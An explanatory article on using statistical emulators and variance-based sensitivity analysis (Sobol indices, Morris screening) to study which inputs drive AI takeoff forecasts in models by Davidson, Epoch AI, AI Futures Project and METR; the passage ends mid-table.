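# Statistical emulators for sensitivity analysis of AI takeoff and risk models

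## What do AI takeoff models calculate, and what is an emulator?

An AI takeoff model is a computer simulation of how fast artificial intelligence might advance from systems that can do some human work to systems that can do all of it, or that far surpass people. Forecasters call this period "takeoff". Because nobody has observed one, they write equations for the things they think drive AI progress (chips, money, researchers, and AI systems that take over part of the research), fill in the unknown numbers with their best guesses, and calculate when takeoff would begin and end.

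Statisticians call a program of this kind a simulator. An emulator, or surrogate model, is a fast statistical approximation of it. An analyst runs the simulator a limited number of times, fits the emulator to the results, and then uses the emulator in its place. One reason to do this is to find out which of the guessed inputs most affect the output. That can be hard to see from the equations alone, because almost all the variables in a takeoff simulator feed back into one another.

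Takeoff simulators differ a great deal in detail, but they have the same basic structure. The user supplies the parameters, which are uncertain numbers such as the returns to software research. The equations calculate next year's state of the world from this year's. Repeating that step produces trajectories, which are curves of software quality, computing power or economic output over time. Milestones are points on these curves that modellers consider important, and the takeoff duration is the time between two of them. Each model has its own milestones, so "takeoff takes three years" means little unless the reader knows which two milestones were used.

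### Four takeoff simulators

The oldest of the four is the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson (2023) presented in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. It estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Its central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so doubling the quality of the software counts the same as doubling the number of chips. At each timestep, the program calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and looks up what share of tasks AI can automate at that level. It then calculates how much software and chips improve and spending grows with AI doing that share of the work. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times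 (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as 20% automation. As a rough check, he assumed effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude per year, which gives eight years with no help from AI. The full simulator, which adds some bottlenecks but also lets AI speed up the research, gives about five years.

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, works differently because each run solves an optimisation problem. It links three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks (using Davidson's gap between partial and full automation), and the third turns automated tasks into economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. A "social planner", an imaginary benevolent ruler, decides how much to invest in order to maximise the value of consumption over time, with later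 consumption discounted. Each year the planner splits output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research, and splits the available compute between training AI and running it. Since the shares in each split must add up to one, that leaves five free choices a year. The program simulates about 160 years in order to report 80, so it has some 800 numbers to tune. It tunes them by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting all of them in the direction that raises the planner's total.

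A search like that can stop in the wrong place. In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI warns that results can contain optimisation errors and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps. This is a problem for anyone emulating GATE, because some of the jumps in its output may be optimisation errors that have nothing to do with AI or economics. Epoch AI also describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts, which show the path that follows from a set of assumptions, and not as its own predictions.

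The third simulator, the *AI Futures Model* (2025, updated that December), comes from a forecasting group called AI Futures Project and has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. To estimate when that will happen, the model extrapolates the length of coding task that AI systems can complete, and adjusts for changing supplies of compute and labour and for AI's own help with the research. The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The third ends with superintelligence, which the group defines as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Across the simulations, this last stage ranges from a takeoff of months to an intelligence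 explosion that stalls until more compute is available. The group also reports that Davidson's older model, which put the arrival of human-level AI around 2040, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated inputs, because compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than he expected.

Thomas Kwa, at the AI evaluation organisation METR, found the AI Futures Model hard to understand. He counted 33 parameters in it and in February 2026 published a version with eight, after about 15 hours of work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* fits in two lines:

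S′ = R · S^(1−β), where R = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ

f = a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of log(C · S)

Here S is software efficiency, S′ its rate of change, L human labour, C compute, and f the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can automate. Feedback enters through the term L/(1−f). When AI does half the tasks, people move to the other half and each remaining task gets twice the labour; at 99% automation it gets a hundred times as much. The exponent α reduces the effect on output. With α at 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour per task multiplies research output by only about 2.5. Kwa also assumes that abundant automated work can never make up for scarce human work. Davidson allows a little of that substitution, and in his model automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between two and eight, depending on how many AIs are running. Kwa presents his model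 as a forecast of when AI research becomes 99% automated, not of how long takeoff lasts afterwards.

Models of AI risk are often much simpler than these. Many multiply a chain of probabilities, such as the probability that someone builds a sufficiently capable system, that the system has dangerous aims if it is built, and that safeguards fail if it has those aims. With invented probabilities, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 gives 3.2%. This calculation runs instantly, and halving any one factor halves the result, whatever the other factors are. In takeoff simulators, the effect of one input depends on others. For example, how much the returns to research matter depends on how much research AI is doing, which depends on how good the software already is.

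### A toy model

A single equation is enough to show the feedback at work. Let S be the level of AI software, starting from 1. Suppose research effort grows as S improves, because better AI does more of the research, in proportion to S^a. Suppose also that ideas get harder to find, so that each unit of effort buys less proportional progress, by a factor S^(−h). Then software grows at the rate g · S^(a−h), where g is the growth rate at the start. Write d for a − h, the strength of the feedback minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and the model is

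dS/dt = g · S^(1+d)

Integrating from S = 1 to S = M gives the time needed to reach any multiple M of the starting level:

T = (1 − M^(−d)) / (d · g), or ln M / g when d = 0

When d is zero, the two forces cancel and software grows exponentially, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. Doublings get faster if d is positive and slower if it is negative. In the table, the milestone is a millionfold improvement and g is 1 per year. These are illustrative calculations from the formula, not forecasts.

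| d | First doubling | Last doubling (500,000 to 1,000,000) | Total time T |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.83 years | 586 years | 1,998 years |
| −0.25 | 0.76 years | 20 years | 122 years |
| 0 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 13.8 years |
| 0.25 | 0.64 years | 9 days | 3.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.59 years | 7 hours | 2.0 years |

Changing the input from −0.5 to 0.5 changes the output by a factor of a thousand. The narrow range of inputs in the first column can therefore make the quantity seem better known than it is.

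The second column shows a bigger problem for forecasters, because the first doubling takes between seven and ten months in every row. One row ends in two years and another in two thousand, but someone who had seen software double once, with ordinary measurement error and no independent knowledge of g, could hardly tell which row applied.

Part of the thousandfold spread comes from the choice of milestone. The time at −d is always M^d times the time at +d, so for a hundredfold improvement the top and bottom rows would differ by only a factor of ten. A millionfold improvement is within one published range: in most of the simulations that METR reports, AI efficiency rises between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold by 2035. *GATE* puts a ceiling on software progress and lets users set it anywhere from 50 to 100 million times the present level. The toy model has no ceiling. For positive d, software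 becomes infinite at time 1/(d · g), which is physically impossible, and at d = 0.5 the model reaches the millionfold milestone less than a day before then.

The range of d also seems reasonable, as far as one can compare. In the toy model, each doubling takes 2^(−d) times as long as the one before, which is 1.19 at d = −0.25 and 0.71 at d = 0.5. AI Futures Project reports a similar ratio for its own model when AI has fully automated the research and only its research taste continues to improve. With median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% the ratio is 0.7 or less. The comparison is loose because these are doublings of research speed, while the toy model's are doublings of software level. Still, AI Futures Project gives substantial probability both to doublings that get longer, which correspond to negative d,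 and to doublings that get shorter, which correspond to positive d.

The other two recent simulators contain the toy equation as a special case. If research output R is held constant, Kwa's model becomes the toy model with d = −β, where β is between 0.3 and 1. When R can vary, automation increases it, which pushes growth back up. GATE's equation for software has one exponent for the returns to research spending and another for ideas getting harder to find. If spending grew in proportion to S (a simplification, since in GATE the planner chooses it), d would be the first exponent minus the second. The default values justified in the GATE paper, 0.14 and 0.32, give d = −0.18, and the permitted ranges allow values of d from about −0.9 to 0.9.

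### How wide is the answer, and what makes it wide?

Nobody knows the true values of a simulator's inputs, so a single run is not very informative. Modelers usually take a Monte Carlo sample instead. They run the simulator many times, each time drawing every input at random from a distribution that expresses its uncertainty, and look at the spread of results. Davidson ran his model 10,000 times. He drew each input from a range between a "conservative" and an "aggressive" value, and correlated some inputs so that fast growth in one kind of AI investment tended to come with fast growth in the others. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years. One in ten took less than 0.8 years, and one in ten took more than 12.5.

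That is an uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely the model's output varies given what one believes about the inputs. A sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs cause that spread. The same 10,000 runs can be used for both, but the percentiles alone don't show which inputs are responsible. The range from 0.8 to 12.5 years could come from one badly understood input or a dozen moderately uncertain ones, and a person deciding what to research next would want to know which.

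The toy model shows the difference between uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis. Suppose g is fixed at 1 and d is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. The time to a millionfold improvement, T, then has a median of 13.8 years, with a one-in-ten chance of being below 2.5 years and a one-in-ten chance of being above 625. If g also varies, between 0.5 and 2, T ranges from one year to almost 4,000. Uncertainty analysis produces these ranges, and sensitivity analysis shows how much each input contributes to them. T is inversely proportional to g, so the fourfold range in g changes T by only a factor of four, while the range in d changes it by a factor of about a thousand. Knowing today's growth rate, g, exactly would therefore barely narrow the forecast, whereas knowing d exactly would narrow it to a fourfold range.

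With two inputs and a formula, you can work out on paper how each input affects the output, but with 33 inputs and no formula, you have to run the simulator, possibly a great many times. Davidson used a one-at-a-time test, which needs few runs. It moves each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. In a system full of feedback, this test can miss the joint effects of two inputs. Methods that detect joint effects need many more runs, and an emulator can help with those.

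### What an emulator is

Emulators came from physics and engineering, where one run of a simulation could occupy a supercomputer. *Historical Perspective*, the opening chapter of Robert Gramacy's textbook on surrogates, describes practitioners who could make only a limited number of runs, or who had lost access to the software when a licence expired. They fitted flexible statistical curves to the runs they had and then used the curves in place of the simulator. The process of choosing runs, making them and fitting the curve became known as a computer experiment. It is like any other experiment except that the data come from code. Many simulators are also deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output, so the curve has no measurement noise to smooth away.

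Three runs of the toy model are enough to build a very small emulator. Suppose the model is slow, and the analyst runs it only at d = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, with g = 1. The results are 1,998, 13.8 and 2.0 years. The emulator is the parabola in d that passes through the logarithms of these results. The three values of d are its design, the set of inputs at which the analyst runs the simulator. At d = 0.25, which is not in the design, the emulator gives 3.6 years and the toy model gives 3.9. At d = −0.25, they give 114 and 122 years. Both of the emulator's estimates are about 7% too low, a small error for three runs.

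The same method fails badly without taking logarithms of the output. With the same simulator, runs and type of curve, a parabola through the raw years gives minus 239 years at d = 0.25.

An emulator is fitted to a simulator's runs, while a simplified simulator has its own equations. Kwa's eight-parameter model is a simplified simulator, not an emulator of the AI Futures Model. He wrote new equations with different assumptions about how research works and did not fit them to the larger model's runs. If the two models disagree, either could be closer to the truth about AI, whereas an emulator that disagrees with its simulator is wrong, because it is meant only to reproduce the simulator's results. Even a perfect emulator therefore reproduces its simulator's mistakes. If the AI Futures Model misrepresents research taste, a perfect emulator of it will too.

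The parabola also gives no estimate of its own error. The user can discover the 7% error only by running the simulator again at the new point, which the emulator was meant to avoid. Largely for this reason, the standard emulator is a Gaussian process, a method that statisticians borrowed from the mapping of mineral deposits. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For every input the analyst has not tried, it gives a prediction and a measure of how far off that prediction might be.

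## What have the models' own sensitivity tests found?

Developers have tested their takeoff simulators without emulators, mostly by changing one input at a time. In each simulator, a few inputs mattered much more than the rest. But the ranking depends on how the modeller sets up the test, and even small choices sometimes change it.

### Seven inputs in the Full Takeoff Model

Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's simulator and ran his experiments. According to the instructions in its code repository, *Full Takeoff Model*, the sensitivity test sets each input in turn to a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, while the others stay at their best guesses. "Aggressive" means faster takeoff. The test then ranks the inputs by the difference in takeoff length between the conservative and aggressive runs.

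From the results, Davidson concluded that seven inputs matter most for takeoff speed, in this order:

1. the training requirement, meaning how much computation it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. the gap, meaning how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation
3. the parallelisation penalty, meaning how far progress falls short of doubling when research effort doubles
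4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier it is to automate software and hardware research than the rest of the economy
6. how much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. how far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run

The ranking alone doesn't show whether the top input's effect is larger than the next one's by months or by years. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the developers' announcement of the model's website for Epoch AI, calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial" and puts more weight on the Monte Carlo sample.

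A one-at-a-time test measures an input's effect over its whole range, so an input can rank high just because its assigned range is wide. According to the repository, the conservative and aggressive values at the ends of each range are the 5th and 95th percentiles of what the modeller believes. But Davidson's Monte Carlo sample treats them as outer limits for nearly all the inputs, drawing only values between them.

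The top two inputs, the training requirement and the gap, are closely connected. If AI able to do everything needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, the gap between AI that can do 20% of the work and AI that can do all of it must be smaller than a factor of 1,000, because the 20% AI also needs more compute than today's largest run. The training requirement also affects takeoff speed. Developers can quickly train a bigger model by using a larger share of the world's chips. If powerful AI is easy to build, they will still have plenty of room to raise that share when takeoff begins, but if it is hard to build, they will have used up most of that room already.

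Davidson tested the training requirement, the input that ranks first for takeoff speed, in a second way. He lowered its median by a factor of 100,000, from about 10^36 arithmetic operations to about 10^31, while all the other inputs still varied at random. The median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

If the training requirement stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation sooner, because AI can start helping with the research at a lower level of compute. A narrow gap is therefore aggressive about takeoff speed but conservative about the date of full automation. Ranking a takeoff model's inputs by importance only makes sense for a particular output.

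The sixth input shows how a number that looks technical can have a large effect. If AI automates a share x of research tasks and unlimited AI labour is available for them, research output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ, a negative number, describes how well abundant work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. Values closer to zero mean that it does so better. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa gives the AI Futures Model's value as about −2, which makes it 1.5, and his own model allows no substitution at all, which makes it 1. With three quarters of the tasks automated, the formula gives factors of 64, 8 and 4. (These are upper limits calculated from the formula, before any allowance for scarce compute or diminishing returns.)

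### Why the best guess gives five years and the median gives three

Davidson traces the difference between his best-guess run and the median of his random runs to two things.

The best-guess gap is four orders of magnitude, but the median gap in the sample is only 3.3. The program replaces any draw that implies AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. Draws with a wide gap and a low training requirement often fail this check, so the sample loses many of its widest gaps. This shortens the median takeoff to about four years.

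The other is that the random runs include cases where research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In those cases, AI has already sped up research considerably by the time it can do 20% of all tasks, which shortens the time remaining. This accounts for the rest of the difference, roughly a year.

The one-at-a-time test starts from the five-year run, in which takeoff is slower than in the typical run of the sample. The inputs might rank differently if the test started from a different run.

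### What a one-at-a-time test misses

A slide presentation of the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, boils it down to two inputs. Takeoff time is the gap, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, divided by the speed at which AI developers cross it. That is a two-input product: the size of the gap times the years needed per order of magnitude. The slides give a median, an aggressive and a conservative value for each input. Combining them in every possible way gives nine takeoff times, in years:

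| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Fast: 2 per year | Median: 1.3 per year | Slow: 0.5 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 16.0 |

A one-at-a-time test covers only the middle row and the middle column of the table. From the middle cell, widening the gap to 8 adds 3.5 years and slowing the speed to 0.5 adds 4.3. Making both changes gives a total of 16 years, compared with 10.5 if the two effects are simply added. The extra 5.5 years come from an interaction, an effect that appears only when both inputs change. The test therefore misses more than a third of the total.

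When the output is a simple product, taking its logarithm removes the interactions between inputs. Widening the gap multiplies the takeoff time by 2.3 and slowing the speed multiplies it by 2.6, and doing both multiplies it by exactly the product of those factors, so the effects add on a log scale. In a simulator with feedback and bottlenecks, there is no guarantee that logarithms or any other transformation will remove the interactions.

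The ranking also depends on the median chosen for the gap, even if the range of each input stays the same. With the inputs at their medians, moving the gap over its whole range changes takeoff by 5.4 years, and moving the speed over its range changes it by 5.3. But the slides give the median gap as "3-4" orders of magnitude. Moving the speed changes takeoff by only 4.5 years if the median gap is 3, which puts the gap first, and by 6 years if it is 4, which puts the speed first.

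An important input can also appear to have no effect. As an invented example, suppose automated chip design shortens takeoff by 4 · x · y years, where x is how good AI gets at designing chips and y is how readily factories adopt the designs. Both run from 0 to 1, and the analyst's best guess for both is 0. Raising either one alone does nothing, but raising both to 1 shortens takeoff by four years.

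Changing one input while holding the rest fixed can also produce combinations that can't occur. In one of his examples, Davidson takes the largest training run so far to be 3 × 10^24 operations. If full automation required 10^28, it would be 3.5 orders of magnitude away. An analyst who lowered the requirement to that level but left the gap at its best guess of four orders of magnitude would be simulating a world in which AI could already do 20% of all cognitive work. The Monte Carlo sample avoids most such cases by correlating the inputs and by redrawing. A one-at-a-time test has no equivalent protection unless the programmer links the two inputs.

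### One input worth twenty-one years

Kwa found that changing a single input to the AI Futures Model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The growth factor determines whether each doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of coding task it can complete, is easier or harder than the last. Small differences in it accumulate over many doublings, much as they did in the toy model. Suppose the horizon still has to double 16 times and the first doubling takes six months. The total is 8 years if every doubling takes equally long, 4.1 years if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 18 years if each takes 10% more. This illustration simplifies the real model, which relates doublings to effective compute and then calculates how fast effective compute grows.

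Kwa does not give the values of the growth factor behind his two dates, so it's hard to know how much of the 21-year spread comes from extreme values. AI Futures Project tested a narrower change and found a smaller effect. With the inputs preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, the Automated Coder arrives in 2029. Making every doubling equally hard delays it to 2034. If the horizon also doubles about every four months, as it has since companies began to scale up reinforcement learning, it arrives in 2030.

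Kokotajlo was not sure that he should have kept his other inputs fixed in those runs. One of them is the time horizon an AI must reach to count as an Automated Coder. He reasoned that if you come to believe that the doublings don't get easier, you have probably changed your view of what a long time horizon means, so you may need a different threshold. This is a more basic objection to one-at-a-time tests than interaction between inputs, because it means that two inputs can describe a single belief even when they can be set separately.

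Kwa responded to the 21-year spread by dropping the input. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for its growth factor to be estimated precisely, and that more direct measures, such as how much faster people work with AI's help, would give tighter estimates. His own model starts from software efficiency growing fivefold a year and assumes no built-in acceleration in the time horizon, which he calls a conservative assumption. This makes the forecast less sensitive, but the model fixes one answer to whether progress will accelerate by itself, and that question remains open.

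### Two inputs in Kwa's model

For his eight-parameter model, Kwa used a better test than the usual one. He plotted the median year in which AI research becomes 99% automated against each input in turn, while drawing the other inputs at random from their ranges. Each point on the curve therefore averages over many possible settings of the other inputs, and the result doesn't depend on one best guess. (The variance-based indices in the next section build on the same idea.)

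Two of the curves rise steeply, those for β (the rate at which software improvements get harder to find) and for 1/v, which Kwa calls automation slowness. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to get from automating 50% of research tasks to automating 73%. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so that factor is between 4.5 and 67. Because automation follows an S-shaped curve, getting from 50% to 99% takes about 4.6 steps of the same size. That requires a thousandfold increase in effective compute at the low end of Kwa's range and an increase of about 240 million times at the high end.

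The remaining inputs have modest effects. One of them is labour's share in research relative to compute, which Kwa expected to surprise some readers. He says this is because automation is multiplying the labour while compute also grows quickly, so it makes little difference which of them research depends on more.

He concluded from the two steep curves that β and automation slowness would both have to be high to get a date after 2036. Even with β at 0.9, close to the top of its range, the median date is only 2034. Automation slowness has to exceed 3.6 to push the median to 2036.

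The plots don't fully show that a late date requires both slowness and β to be high. When slowness is above 3.6 and β is drawn from its whole range, the median is 2036 or later, so about half of those runs end after 2036 without β being fixed at a high value. If Kwa's distribution for slowness is symmetric, roughly one draw in ten is above 3.6. Measuring how often a late date needs both inputs to be high would require varying them together and plotting the result over a grid.

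A bigger limitation is that the plots can't show the effect of inputs Kwa did not vary. In his note for METR, he names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties behind timelines, but he uses a single figure for today's rate of progress, fivefold a year. He also uses one path for future compute and one for the number of researchers, although he says a slowdown in both around 2030 is part of what it would take for progress to "hit a wall".

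### Few inputs or many?

Kwa built his model partly because he distrusts the detail in the larger one. Each added mechanism is another assumption that might be wrong and another number to guess, and a model with 33 such numbers is prone to overfitting. He grants that more detail can improve accuracy and that a complex world may need a complex model. His own model leaves out time horizon, full automation and research taste, and it reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. He concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

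AI Futures Project's own basic sensitivity analysis found that some inputs matter much more than others, and the five most influential are now the main sliders on the model's website. The agreement between Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that share assumptions tend to produce similar results. Kwa took many of his ranges from other timelines models and from asking around, and after 2030 his compute path approximates the one in the AI Futures Model.

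The best argument for modelling the mechanisms is the group's own revised forecast. Its earlier model, published in April 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*, gave January 2027 as the date for a "superhuman coder", a milestone somewhat beyond the Automated Coder, when all inputs were at their medians. The new model gives December 2031. Of the five-year difference, about one year comes from new estimates of the inputs and another from slower projected growth in compute and staff. Two come from a different treatment of how much partly automated research speeds things up, since the old model left out diminishing returns and had a bug that exaggerated the speed-up. The remaining year comes from adding the compute that researchers need for experiments, which the old model did not include.

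So about three of the five years come from changes to the equations. No amount of varying the old model's inputs would have revealed a mechanism that wasn't in it. Similarly, one of the largest effects that Davidson reports for the Full Takeoff Model is not in his ranking. His best-guess takeoff lasts five years, but it would last about 12 if AI gave no help in research or the economy. Kokotajlo has said that disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more for estimating its speed than evidence about the values of particular inputs.

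The bug supports Kwa's argument, however, because a mistake like that is easier to make, and harder for an outsider to notice, in a model that takes days to understand. His two-line model seems good enough to check the AI Futures Model's date for when AI research becomes almost fully automated. It doesn't help with the length of takeoff after that date, because the AI Futures Model's fast takeoffs come largely from improving research taste, which by Kwa's count takes another six or so inputs to model.

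More inputs also make a thorough test much harder. Testing 33 inputs one at a time, at three values each, takes 67 runs. But those inputs form 528 pairs, any of which might interact, and running every combination of the three values would take more than five quadrillion runs. Eight inputs form only 28 pairs and 6,561 combinations, which a fast simulator can run in full.

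## How is uncertainty divided among the inputs, and when does that need an emulator?

A random sample can measure the joint effects of 33 inputs without running every combination, which would be infeasible. The analyst draws all the inputs at random, as in any Monte Carlo sample, and estimates how much the spread in the output would shrink, on average, if one input became known. The usual measure of spread is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The mathematician Ilya Sobol showed how to split variance into shares for single inputs, pairs, triples and so on, which add up to one.

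### Dividing the variance

Write the simulator as Y = f(X1, …, Xk), where Y is the output, such as takeoff duration, and the k inputs are independent, so that learning one of them says nothing about the others. Any such function splits into pieces:

Y = f0 + Σ fi(Xi) + Σ fij(Xi, Xj) + …

The constant f0 is the mean of Y. The piece for a single input is fi(Xi) = E[Y | Xi] − f0, the average output when input i is fixed at a given value and the other inputs vary, minus the overall mean. The piece for a pair is fij(Xi, Xj) = E[Y | Xi, Xj] − fi − fj − f0, the joint effect of the two inputs beyond their separate effects. Pieces for larger groups are defined the same way.

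Each piece after f0 averages zero, and because the inputs are independent, no two pieces are correlated. The variance of Y is therefore the sum of the variances of the pieces, with no cross terms left over. Dividing each one by Var(Y) gives its share. With 33 inputs there are billions of shares, so analysts usually report two numbers per input:

first-order index: Si = Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y)

total index: Ti = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xi)] / Var(Y)

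Si is the share of the output's variance that input i explains on its own. Ti also includes all of its interactions with other inputs, and equals the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every other input.

The takeoff time from Davidson's slides, a product of two inputs, makes a good example. Let X1 be the capability gap and X2 the pace, meaning the years needed per order of magnitude, each divided by its own mean so that both average 1. Suppose their variances are 1 and 0.25 (invented values). Then

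X1·X2 = 1 + (X1 − 1) + (X2 − 1) + (X1 − 1)(X2 − 1)

and each term on the right is one of Sobol's pieces.

| Piece | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Pace alone | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Gap and pace together | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The total indices are 0.83 for the gap and 0.33 for the pace. They add up to more than one because both include the interaction.

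Learning the gap exactly would remove two thirds of the variance on average, but the effect depends on how large the gap turns out to be. Suppose the gap has an 80% chance of being half its mean and a 20% chance of being three times its mean, which gives the variance of 1 assumed above. If the gap is small, the variance of takeoff time falls from 1.5 to 0.06, but if it is large, the variance rises to 2.25 because a large gap multiplies the remaining uncertainty about the pace. Research on the gap could therefore leave us less certain about takeoff time than before.

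Sobol's indices also measure the interaction that the one-at-a-time test missed in the chip-design example, where takeoff shortens by 4 · x · y years. If x and y are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each has a first-order index of 0.43, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.14.

An input with a first-order index of zero can still affect the output. If the output is the product of two inputs that both average zero, for example, increasing one input raises or lowers the output depending on the sign of the other. Both first-order indices are then zero, and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. The total index includes interactions, so it is the one to check before dropping an input.

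The shares also depend on the scale of the output. On a log scale, the product becomes a sum, so the inputs don't interact. If the gap and the pace are both lognormal with the same means and variances as before, their shares are then 0.76 and 0.24. Both divisions are correct, but the earlier one applies to differences in years and this one to proportional differences.

*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) describes an alternative, the delta index, which measures how much the whole distribution of the output changes when an input becomes known. Taking the logarithm of the output doesn't change the index. In the paper's test case, a ten-input model of the strength of materials, the delta index and Sobol's indices rank different inputs second.

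Variance is a poor guide when the extremes matter most, and heavy tails make it worse. One simple remedy is to change the output. To find out which inputs decide whether takeoff lasts less than a year, the analyst records a 1 for each run in which it does and a 0 for the rest, then divides the variance of these values among the inputs.

### Estimating the shares

Following the formula for Si literally would be expensive. The analyst would fix the gap at, say, a thousand values and make a thousand runs at each, which is a million runs for one input. The standard shortcut is the pick-freeze method. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) explains the name: the analyst freezes one input and picks new random values for the rest. Two runs that share input i and nothing else have outputs Y and Y′, and

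Var(E[Y | Xi]) = Cov(Y, Y′)

If the outputs tend to be high together and low together, the shared input must be responsible, because it's the only thing the two runs have in common. The procedure goes like this:

1. Draw two independent samples, A and B, each with N complete sets of inputs.
2. For each input, make a mixed sample M by copying B and replacing only that input's values with the ones from A.
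3. Run the simulator on A, on B and on all k mixed samples. This takes N(k + 2) runs.
4. Estimate the variance as V = Σ(yA − yB)² / 2N, and the indices as

Si ≈ Σ yA · (yM − yB) / (N · V)

Ti ≈ Σ (yM − yB)² / (2N · V)

*Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) gives these formulas and credits the design to Andrea Saltelli. The formula for the total index uses the difference between the outputs of M and B. Because M and B differ only in input i, this difference is the effect of changing that input while the others stay at some random setting. The formula repeats this one-at-a-time test from N different starting points.

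In the takeoff example, one row of A might have a gap of 3 and a pace of 0.5, so its takeoff time is 1.5. The matching row of B has a gap of 0.5 and a pace of 1.5, which gives 0.75. The mixed row takes its gap from A and its pace from B, which gives 4.5. Replacing the gap in the row of B therefore changes the output by 3.75. Half the square of that is 7.0. Over many rows, the average of these values converges to 1.25, which is 0.83 of the total variance of 1.5.

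The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The error matters most for weak inputs. If the analyst calculates the covariance of Y and Y′ directly with N = 1,024, the typical error for an input with no effect is about 0.03. But 33 first-order indices that add up to at most one also average 0.03 or less, so noise could change most of the ranking. The formulas in step 4 are more accurate for weak inputs. When an input has no effect, M and B give identical outputs, so the estimate is exactly zero. *Nested Simulation Methods* also covers a variant by Art Owen that works well for indices below about 0.1 but needs four sets of inputs instead of two.

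In theory Ti can never be smaller than Si, but the estimates don't always respect that. When they don't, N is probably too small.

### Morris screening

An analyst with 33 inputs may want to discard most of them before using thousands of runs to study the rest. Morris screening does this with few runs. The analyst starts from a random setting of all the inputs, changes them one after another by a fixed step, and records how much the output changes each time. One pass over k inputs takes k + 1 runs. After several passes from different random starting points, the analyst looks at the mean and spread of each input's effects.

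If the effects are all zero, the input doesn't matter, at least at the points tried. If they are all the same, its effect is linear and additive. If they vary, either the input interacts with others or its effect is curved, and the method doesn't show which. In the takeoff example, if the range of each input is proportional to its standard deviation, moving the gap has twice the average effect of moving the pace, but the spread of effects is the same for both because they share a single interaction.

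Francom and Nachtsheim screened their ten-input model in four passes, which took 44 runs. The three inputs that stood out also stood out in a full variance analysis, with first-order indices of about 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05. For 33 inputs, ten passes would take 340 runs. If eight inputs survived, a pick-freeze analysis with N = 1,024 would take 10,240 runs for those eight, compared with 35,840 for all 33.

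An analysis that uses a few starting points can easily miss an interaction that appears only in a small part of the input space, such as where the returns to research and the degree of automation are both near the top of their ranges. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel in the mean, so the spread of the effects matters as much as the mean.

### Inputs that depend on each other

The decomposition assumed independent inputs, but the inputs to takeoff models are dependent. Epoch AI's code for the Full Takeoff Model includes a table in which users set the correlations between inputs. The capability gap also depends on the training requirement, because the gap can't exceed the distance between today's largest training run and full automation. At Davidson's median requirement, that distance is about 11.5 orders of magnitude, which leaves room for a gap of eight, the widest he finds plausible.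 If the requirement is below about 3 × 10^32 operations, a gap of eight is impossible.

When inputs are dependent, the pieces of the decomposition are correlated, so the cross terms no longer vanish and there is no obvious way to divide the variance they represent among the inputs. Suppose, for example, that full automation is either 4 or 12 orders of magnitude away, with equal probability. The gap is 2 orders of magnitude when the distance is 4, and either 2 or 6, with equal probability, when the distance is 12. Takeoff lasts one year per order of magnitude in the gap, so its duration in years equals the gap.

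| Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Distance to full automation | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Sum | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

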